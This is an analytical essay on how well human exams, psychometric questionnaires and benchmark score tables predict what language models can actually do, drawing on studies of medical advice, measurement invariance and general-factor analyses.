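Models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, according to Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). To find out whether this helps patients, they ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants played the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

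The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

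The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, and participants often gave too little information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details. Participants also failed to use many of the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Participants were therefore only slightly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad ones.

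Bean and colleagues then compared these results with the models' scores on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Patients simulated by another language model were a poor substitute for real people. They did better on average, and their results predicted the human results weakly for the course of action and not at all for the conditions.

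The study had no group that talked to a doctor, so we can't tell how much accuracy a human expert would have lost in the same conversations. Doctors learn to interview patients, a skill that written exams don't test well in people or models. For research, the models' results without users may be more informative, since an AI system running an experiment wouldn't depend on a member of the public to describe it. Even when given the whole case, the models chose the right course of action only a little more than half the time. Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions (99.2%) and the worst at choosing what to do (48.8%), so in this small group, accuracy on the first task was a poor predictor of accuracy on the second.

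All three models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better without a user. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether real users would benefit. They also cite earlier work in which doctors using a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, while the model alone did better than both groups.

The bar exam allows a similar rough comparison in law. Its written half requires candidates to analyse a situation and draft documents, which is closer to a lawyer's work than choosing among four answers. GPT-4 did worse on this half, scoring at the 15th percentile of successful candidates, compared with the 69th on multiple choice. But the written half is still an exam, with no client or opponent, and the doubts about the marking apply here too.

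### From a pass to a job

If a model passes a professional exam, we can conclude that it can do the job only if the model really has the ability to pass, people who pass can generally do the job, and a pass means the same for the model as it does for people.

GPT-4's bar result is fairly good evidence that it could pass the exam it took. *Caveat Lector* (2024) objects that a single success on one version of a problem doesn't show that the model will solve similar problems later. Martínez's repeat of the multiple-choice part only partly answers this objection, because he used official questions of the same kind and did not repeat the written part. It is also hard to rule out that a model has seen the questions before. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) tested models before training them on bar questions, but its researchers could not be sure what the models had already seen in pretraining.

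Passing a professional exam is weaker evidence of a person's ability to do the job than it sounds. Martínez notes that the Uniform Bar Exam doesn't test the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work. Few clients would want to hire someone who had learned only to pass the exam, even if that person had a licence.

The assumption that a pass means the same for a model as for a human is even weaker. Human candidates take the bar exam without books, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively takes it "open-book" because of its training text. Lawyers must also do things the exam doesn't test, such as counselling a nervous client, and Riemer and Peter argue that we can't infer from a model's pass whether it could do them.

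A model that is a poor lawyer could still be very good at finding the relevant clause in a contract, but we would need to test it on that task.

### Did better exam scores bring more useful models?

A good reason to take exam results seriously is that models with better scores have also turned out to be more useful, whatever the exams measure. OpenAI had people compare responses to 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and the OpenAI API, and they preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts. GPT-4 also solved 67.0% of the programming exercises in HumanEval, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. More recently, Claude Fable 5 beat its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, by more than seven points on Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder, it also scored higher on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of real-world knowledge work, with 1,932 to Opus 4.8's 1,890.

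The reply is right about the direction of the difference. Someone who relied only on the exam results in March 2023 would have correctly predicted that GPT-4 would be more useful than GPT-3.5. Exam results can predict usefulness without causing it.

Exam scores were a poor guide to how much more useful the models would be. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. On the standard scale, Fable 5's 42-point lead over Opus 4.8 means it should win about 56% of their comparisons. That is a real improvement, but nobody could have predicted it from a seven-point difference on Humanity's Last Exam. A jump from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the bar exam would turn a weak law student into a very strong one, but OpenAI's raters still preferred the older model's response, or had no preference, on almost 30% of prompts.

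Comparing each model with its predecessor also makes the link between exam scores and work look stronger than it may be. Newer models tend to have more computing power, more data and better post-training, so almost everything about them goes up together, including price. Fable 5 costs twice as much per unit of text as Opus 4.8. A stricter test would check whether, among models from about the same time, those with higher exam scores do better work. Bean and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind, with three models and ten scenarios, and found almost no relationship between exam accuracy and users' results. Those results also reflected the users' own mistakes, so the relationship could be stronger for models that work alone.

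## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

When psychologists translate an American questionnaire for use in Japan, they compare the two groups' answers to check whether a score of 80 means the same thing in both countries. The same methods can show whether a score of 90% on a physics exam reflects the same ability in a language model as in a student.

### How psychologists build a test

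*Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023) describes how John C. Raven developed his matrix test in the 1930s. He started from a theory. Spearman, with whom he had studied, held that general intelligence includes an ability to make sense of confusing material, and Raven wrote his questions to measure that ability. He used puzzles made of shapes because some of the people he planned to test couldn't read and some would take the test in noisy workplaces. The puzzles were alike in kind, and he ordered them from easy to hard to form a scale. Someone who fails one puzzle will probably fail the harder ones after it.

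As more people took the test, their results gave better estimates of how hard each puzzle was. The last step is validation, or collecting evidence that a test measures what its designers intended. Scores on Raven's test, for example, correlate highly with scores on other intelligence tests. For a recruitment test, the evidence should include its predictive validity.

Personality questionnaires usually measure several traits at once, so their designers also need factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together. The Big Five Inventory is based on the assumption that people differ mainly in open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its designers wrote statements for each trait and asked a sample of adults how well each statement described them. If answers to a statement about extraversion also depend on neuroticism, the designers can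 drop the statement and analyse the rest again.

Researchers used people's answers to work out how hard Raven's puzzles are and which statements indicate extraversion. Those samples included no language models, and the theories behind the tests were also about people. A model still gets a score, but Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

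### When equal scores mean different abilities

To describe the link between a trait and an item score, psychologists often use Spearman's equation with an added intercept:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\xi$ is the person's level of the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected score at a trait level of zero, and the loading $\lambda_i$ is now in points per unit of the trait.

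In 1993 the psychometrician William Meredith defined what it takes for a test to work the same way in different groups. A test has measurement invariance if, for every score, trait level and group,

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

$F$ is the probability of getting a particular score or lower, $y$ is a level of the trait and $g$ is the candidate's group. The equation means that once we know a candidate's trait level, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score.

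Suppose an exam as a whole has an intercept of 50 and a loading of 10 in people. If we ignore noise, a score of 80 means a trait level of 3, because 50 + 10 × 3 = 80. If the intercept in models is 75 and the loading is 5, the same score means a trait level of only 1. The intercept might be higher because models can get many of the marks by recalling textbook passages. A model that scores 80 has the same trait level as a person who scores 60, but a model that scores 90 matches a person who scores 80, so subtracting the same number of points from every model's score wouldn't fix the comparison.

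Invariance also has weaker forms. Configural invariance requires only that the same items go with the same traits in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. If models had the human loading of 10 but an intercept of 75, a ten-point gap within either group would mean a difference of one unit in the trait. A model's score of 80, however, would still mean a trait level of only 0.5. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore argues that direct comparisons of scores between groups can't be interpreted without evidence of scalar invariance, or of its equivalent for ratings.

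### Two ways a test can fail in a model

Sühr and colleagues separate two problems. In a population mismatch, the intercepts and loadings that researchers estimated in people are wrong for models, but researchers could in principle re-estimate them from models' answers. In a construct mismatch, the trait itself may not carry over, because psychologists defined it by observing people, who have bodies and live among other people. New estimates wouldn't help in that case, since models might have no single trait for them to describe. "Research talent" could fail to carry over in this way if the skills that make it up in people vary separately in models.

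For example, Sühr and colleagues tested the Big Five Inventory statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" on people and on GPT-4. In a sample of 470 people, it had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation, and the loading on neuroticism was almost the same (0.24). The researchers also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

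They add that a model can have an average score similar to a person's without having the trait. People's average scores on these questionnaires are often close to 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some items are scored in reverse, so agreeing with "I am introverted" lowers the score for extraversion. A program that answered 4 to everything would score 4 on the normal items and 2 on the reversed ones, which averages to 3 if there are equal numbers of each.

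### Evidence from personality and attitude tests

Some language models do answer a little like that program. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared three models with about a million people who had taken a 50-item test online. They measured how much higher each respondent scored on the normal items than on the reversed ones. The gap averaged close to zero for people and was about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's gap was 0.6 points, larger than that of 89% of people, but this could have been chance.

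The researchers then had the models fill in the Big Five Inventory while playing various characters, such as someone who loves to hike. In people the items form five clear groups, but they did not in any of the models' answers. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) reports a similar comparison, without characters, between 365 people and about 400 runs of each of three GPT models. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. Fitting the expected six traits to GPT-3.5's answers produced some estimated correlations between traits above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, and for GPT-4 the calculation did not reach a solution.

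These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the five traits describe differences between people, while 400 runs of GPT-4 are more like one person filling in the questionnaire 400 times. We wouldn't expect the small changes in that person's answers to form five neat groups either. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) also objects that invariance is hard to achieve even between groups of people, and the expected traits fitted only moderately well in Peereboom and colleagues' human sample.

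Newer models can do better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave models information about particular people and had them answer as those people. Given only demographic details, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b met the standard for configural invariance. Qwen 3.5 Plus met it only after the researchers removed some items, most of them reverse-scored. But configural invariance is the weakest form of measurement invariance, and a model that imitates a varied group of people well should reproduce the pattern in their answers whether or not it has any traits of its own.

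Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, avoided much of this difficulty by treating each of 17 models as one individual. They gave the models standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then looked at their behaviour in related tasks. The sexism task was to write reference letters for men and women, the racism task was to recommend neighbourhoods to black and white users moving to an American city, and the moral values task was to give advice on everyday dilemmas.

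The tests correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But on all three tests, the scores correlated only weakly or negatively with behaviour, so nobody could have used them to choose the least biased model. Models with low racism scores tended to steer black and white users towards more unequal neighbourhoods. With so few models, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, so some of the negative correlations may not be real.

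Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women may trigger a model's safety training when a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the test would partly measure how well the model recognises a sensitive question. A test written specially for models won't necessarily solve this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that what models reported about themselves on a questionnaire designed for them also differed from how they behaved.

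### Ability tests, question by question

Most of the evidence on whether tests measure the same thing in language models as in people concerns attitudes and personality, and it may not apply to exams. A physics problem has a right answer, so a tendency to agree with statements doesn't help a model answer it, and the model has to solve the problem rather than report that it can.

Researchers can check exams by comparing how hard each question is for people and for models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, did this with 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. They used the Rasch model, in which the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly is

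$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If an exam measures the same ability in models as in people, the questions should come in roughly the same order of difficulty for both. The researchers compared the models' difficulties with results from real students:

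| Exam | Questions | Correlation between difficulty for people and for models | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

The last column alone doesn't show a failure of invariance, since a very able person would also solve most of the hard questions. The correlations are better evidence, but about three quarters of the medical questions were so easy for the models that there was little variation in difficulty left to correlate. This can't fully explain the low correlations, because more of the SAT mathematics questions than of the Cambridge questions were that easy, yet the correlation is higher for SAT mathematics.

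The models rarely failed on questions that students find easy. On every exam, at most 1.3% of the questions that were easiest for people were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models. But the questions students find hard were a poor guide to which ones the models found hard.

Results on other medical exams are mixed. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared how difficult questions were for students and for models on two exams, using more than 3,200 questions from each, and found correlations of 0.32 and 0.33. In *Factors Associated With the Accuracy of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 and three other early chatbots did better on the questions that students did better on, and *Evaluation of the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* found the same in nearly all its comparisons on the Polish medical final exam. *Assessing the Efficacy of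 Ortho GPT* found no meaningful relationship on orthopaedic questions. Models and students seem to share some sources of difficulty, but a correlation of about 0.3 leaves roughly 90% of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

Language models may resemble one another more than they resemble people in which questions they get right. On a small set of questions in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people's accuracy on each question correlated at only 0.05 to 0.21 with the language models' accuracy, while most pairs of models correlated at 0.41 to 0.82. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) proposes using item response theory to detect students who cheat with AI on multiple-choice tests, which depends on chatbots and students making different mistakes.

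A question shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for equally able members of another. This can happen even when the same models answer the same question in two languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found it in an average of 31.8% of the MMLU questions it tested when comparing other languages with English, and in 69% for Swahili. A model's MMLU score in Swahili therefore can't be compared directly with its score in English. People differ from models in far more than language, so their scores on the same test may not be comparable either.

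The problems on Raven's test therefore have a different order of difficulty for models than for people. If a student can't solve a problem of medium difficulty, an examiner can reasonably guess that the student would fail the harder ones, but can't safely make the same guess about a model.

### Forecasting without invariance

A developer who wants to forecast research performance can reply that invariance doesn't matter, because they only need to measure how exam scores relate to research performance among models.

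This reply is correct. In the worked example, suppose each unit of the trait lets a person or model complete ten more research projects out of a hundred, starting from none at a trait level of zero. For people, the forecast is the score minus 50, so someone who scores 80 should complete 30 projects. For models, it is the score minus 75, doubled, so a model that scores 80 should complete 10 and one that scores 90 should complete 30. Both formulas give correct forecasts even though the exam isn't invariant. The human formula would have predicted 30 and 40 for the two models.

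Sühr and colleagues accept a similar point about rankings. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracies changed but their order stayed much the same. But such rankings are reliable only among models trained on the same data. MMLU has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry, so extra training on law could raise a model's rank without making it better at science.

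But if we accept this reply, decades of data on students no longer support the forecast. Someone would also have to measure the relationship again when developers change how they train models. It isn't clear what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, but many of them are versions of a few pretrained models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,500 people would. The new relationship might also be weak, as it was for the tests of sexism and racism.

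Even if the exam measures the same thing in models as in humans, the argument from humans could still fail for models, because they could lack the research skills that the exam leaves out.

Benchmark designers often provide little evidence of what their scores mean. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of these presented evidence of construct validity, meaning that the score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. The reviewers were fairly generous, since they counted some authors' suggestions that their design captured what users want. Only 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just under a third (31.2%)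 made a comparison with a more realistic setting, which is the closest of these checks to what forecasting requires.

Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American mathematics contest that many developers use as a benchmark, to show how a test designed for humans can mislead when given to models. The contest doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A student who solves them could also solve versions with larger numbers, given a calculator and a little more time. We can't infer the same from a language model's score, because models can struggle with arithmetic on large numbers.

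## The general factor in language model benchmark scores

To look for a general factor in language models, researchers can make a table of scores with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They then analyse it the way psychologists analyse people's scores on intelligence tests.

If models' abilities are correlated, as people's are, a high exam score is some evidence about abilities the exam doesn't test. The correlations are stronger in models than in people. But newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, and this alone can produce a strong correlation between two otherwise unrelated abilities.

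### From a table of scores to a general factor

The simplest method is principal component analysis. Researchers first rescale each benchmark so that its scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then look for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. If $z_{mj}$ is model $m$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight on that benchmark, the sum is

$$G_m = \sum_j w_j z_{mj}$$

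where the squares of the weights add up to 1. With the best weights, this sum is the first principal component. If the weights are all positive and about equal, it ranks models much as their average score would. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

The variance of each component is its eigenvalue. With $K$ benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to $K$, so dividing an eigenvalue by $K$ gives that component's share of all the variation in the table. If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component's share is

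$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73 between them, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance in scores. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would explain only one twelfth, or 8%.

Factor analysis, which starts from Spearman's equation, models only the correlations and sets aside the part of each score specific to one test. In the same example, every loading would be 0.85, and the factor would account for 73% of the variation in each benchmark. The first component's share is slightly higher because it also includes a little of the variation specific to each benchmark.

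Percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Some researchers report the general factor's share of all the variation in scores, and others report its share of the common variation, which leaves out the part specific to each benchmark. If a researcher extracts only one factor, its share of the common variation is 100% by definition, however weak the correlations between benchmarks are.

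Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They generate many tables of random numbers the same size as the real score table and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the corresponding random ones. Small tables can produce large eigenvalues by chance, so a real second factor in a small table has to be fairly strong to pass.

### Stronger correlations than in people

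In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were near copies, so the researchers removed those that looked too similar, mostly by comparing names and sizes. This left 591 models. Two larger samples, filtered less strictly to 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

The correlations between the 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of all the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The researchers had planned to fit a general factor with four broad abilities below it (reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and mathematics), but the calculation gave negative variances, which are impossible. The 66% comes from a model they tried afterwards, with a general factor and one smaller factor for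 knowledge and reading combined.

Test scores correlate more strongly for models than for people partly because models are easier to test. People get tired and lose concentration, and few would sit through 10,000 questions. The resulting random error lowers the correlations between tests. For two equally reliable tests, the observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by their reliability, which is 1 for a test with no random error. Ilić and Gignac put the median reliability of their tests at 0.97 and that of human intelligence tests at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Dividing the observed correlations by these figures gives about 0.75 for models and 0.61 for people, so reliability could account for a little under half of the gap.

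The tests were also more alike than those in a good human test battery. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test. Verbal tests from the Wechsler scales, a standard set of intelligence tests for people, correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, closer to the figure for models but still below it.

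The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two short sets of elementary mathematics questions. Models answered only about a third of these correctly on average, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the difference between their scores was probably luck.

Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or something more like achievement, meaning expertise a model has picked up from its training data. Krakauer says they settled on achievement, but they wrote that this "remains to be determined".

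Later studies with newer models and other benchmarks found a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the total variation. Epoch AI's median rank correlation of 0.73 covers 17 benchmarks, sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for two of different kinds, though Epoch AI's notes on its method swap these two figures. Either way, a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark. However, some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

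Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two dimensions were enough to describe most of their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Each score is roughly the model's level on the first dimension times the benchmark's dependence on that dimension, plus the same product for the second dimension. In the largest parts of the table with no missing scores, the two dimensions accounted for over 90% of the variation. Less than a quarter of the whole table was filled in, but a method based on this structure could estimate scores it had not been given with a median error of 4.6 points.

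### One number for every model

If a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, we can try to place every model on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

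where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the Rasch model from item response theory with an added slope, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%.

With this method, researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. For example, an old model might have a score on an easy benchmark and a new model on a hard one, while models from the years between have scores on both.

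Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't really capture what a model can do, and they chose it for simplicity. It still predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. The finished index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, but this is less impressive than it sounds because any sensible average correlates with its components.

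### How progress can create the factor

Suppose eight models, four old and four new, take a physics exam and a set of research tasks. The old models' scores on the exam and the research tasks are (20, 20), (20, 30), (30, 20) and (30, 30). The new models' scores are (80, 80), (80, 90), (90, 80) and (90, 90).

Among the old models, the exam is useless for predicting research performance. Those that score 20 on the exam average 25 on the research tasks, and so do those that score 30. The correlation is 0, and it is also 0 among the new models. But if we put all eight in one table, the correlation is 0.97. The reason is that the variance between the generations is 900, since each generation's average is 30 points from the overall mean of 55, while the variance within a generation is only 25:

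$$r = \frac{900}{900 + 25} = 0.97$$

The first principal component would account for 99% of the variation in the pooled table but 50% within either generation, the lowest share possible with two tests.

Shoe size and reading skill correlate in children because both increase with age. Similarly, in the example, both scores improved between model generations, but a single ability need not explain both gains. The developers might have added physics problems to the training data and, separately, trained the new models to run experiments.

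The pooled correlation is correct. Someone choosing between an old model and a new one should take the new one, and the exam scores would help them do that, but so would the release dates. The exam scores wouldn't help someone choose among the four new models.

Real score tables mix model generations in this way. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to correlate more strongly with one another. Scores on METR's time horizon, for example, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order.

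Model size can have the same effect as release date, and it can even reverse a correlation, so the correlation between two benchmarks depends on which models are included. Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed a public leaderboard of 4,576 models in *BenchScope*. Across all the models, scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of about 0.50. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64, so models that were better at MATH tended to be worse at MuSR. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size and caution that the negative correlation applies only to that group.

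### What remains after adjusting for size and date

Three studies have tried to remove these effects from real scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of puzzles such as tracking objects that people swap. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. He then calculated how the differences between actual and predicted scores correlate across tasks. These correlations show whether a model that is unusually good at one task for its number of parameters also tends to be unusually good at the others.

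Developers of leading models mostly keep parameter counts secret, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. The data came from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. Zhu used the 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Each entry is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Krakauer also adjusted for release date, using 19 models and five benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA).

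| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Number of parameters | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |

The general factor got weaker in all three studies but did not disappear in any of them, whereas it would disappear in the example with two generations. The remaining correlation in Kearns' data, 0.48, is about the same as the average for people.

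Kearns goes further, arguing that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In his own data, an ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the common variation, while a model that takes size into account gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%. But a version that rescales the scores in the same way and leaves size out gave almost the same result, with 41% and 37%. The rescaling, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have split the dominant factor.

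The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 doesn't depend on that comparison, so it is better evidence that size accounts for part of the correlation. It could also understate the effect of progress in general. Developers can improve a model without adding parameters, for example by training it on more or better text, and adjusting for parameters alone wouldn't remove the effects of such improvements.

Zhu's results are less certain than they appear in the table. Release date accounted for 50.5% of the variation in the first factor. Before the analysis, Zhu set a threshold of 15 percentage points for the drop in the factor's share after the adjustment. The actual drop was 14.9 points, so Zhu reports the hypothesis as not met. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. With only one entry for each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

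None of these adjustments gives the true strength of the general factor. Zhu points out that newer models use newer data, algorithms and post-training, so removing the effect of release date also removes real improvement. If a single ability had driven all the progress since 2019, adjusting for date would remove much of that ability's effect on the scores.

Zhu's data suggest that benchmark scores help predict other scores even when we already know a model's release date. Release timing and scale alone accounted for 46% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks of practical work, while a model's average score on the other benchmarks accounted for 77%.

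### Is one factor enough?

The four benchmarks of practical work, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, are closer to a job than an exam is. GDPval contains professional tasks, Terminal-Bench tests models working through a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test agents that use tools over many steps. Zhu tested in two ways whether these benchmarks measure a separate ability or the same thing as the academic ones.

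In the first test, Zhu adjusted the scores for release date and checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a separate factor. They did not, because parallel analysis supported only one factor for the whole table. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks grouped together, but two of the three pairs of factors correlated at around 0.7. Zhu treats this grouping as a hypothesis for a later study.

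In the second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One set of predictions used a model's average score, and another used three factors. With linear methods, which fitted best, the average accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the economic scores and the three factors accounted for 80.8%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The mean squared error on the rescaled scores fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

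The economic benchmarks don't form a factor of their own, but several factors predict them better than a single number does. Both results can hold because a second dimension can be too weak to count as a factor and still improve a prediction slightly. With 96 entries, the second eigenvalue had to exceed 1.57 to count as a factor, and it was 0.91.

The extra information isn't specific to practical work, either, because three factors also improved the predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, and by slightly more on average. With decision-tree methods, which split the models into groups by their scores, the single average did better than the three factors, although these methods fitted the economic scores worse overall.

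Zhu's second test is also easier than predicting research performance from exam scores alone. When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks were still among the predictors. A forecast from exam scores would have no such closely related predictors. Zhu notes that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test.

Even when benchmark scores share a strong general factor, the model with the best overall score can be a poor choice for a particular job. On the leaderboard that Sha and Zhao studied, the six benchmarks provided only about as much independent information as 1.7 unrelated ones, yet the model with the highest average score ranked 441st in mathematics.

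### Did reasoning models weaken the factor?

Krakauer's title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to a change over time. He divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component separately in each, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
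| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024 all developers followed the same recipe of larger networks and more data, so their models improved at everything together. After that, they began to specialise. Some models used more computing power for reasoning, and others were trained specifically for code or used tools.

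This may be true, but the 64% is hardly evidence for it. Krakauer writes that four models are too few for a statistical test on four benchmarks. The share would probably be about as high if the benchmarks were unrelated. With four models, three components always account for all the variation, and the largest usually accounts for well over a third. If the scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the first component would account for roughly 60% on average.

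The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, but still only eight in one period and seven in the next. Range restriction could also be part of the cause, since leading models were approaching full marks on the older benchmarks. In Zhu's newer and larger table, the first component still accounted for 79.4% of the variation across 12 benchmarks in July 2026, which doesn't suggest that the general factor has collapsed, though some of that share again comes from the range of release dates.

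Krakauer also finds signs that models specialise. After he removed the general factor (the first component) from the scores on five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off between abilities.

But removing the first component produces negative correlations whether or not there is a trade-off. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. If the remaining scores varied equally on all five benchmarks, their correlations would average −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found.

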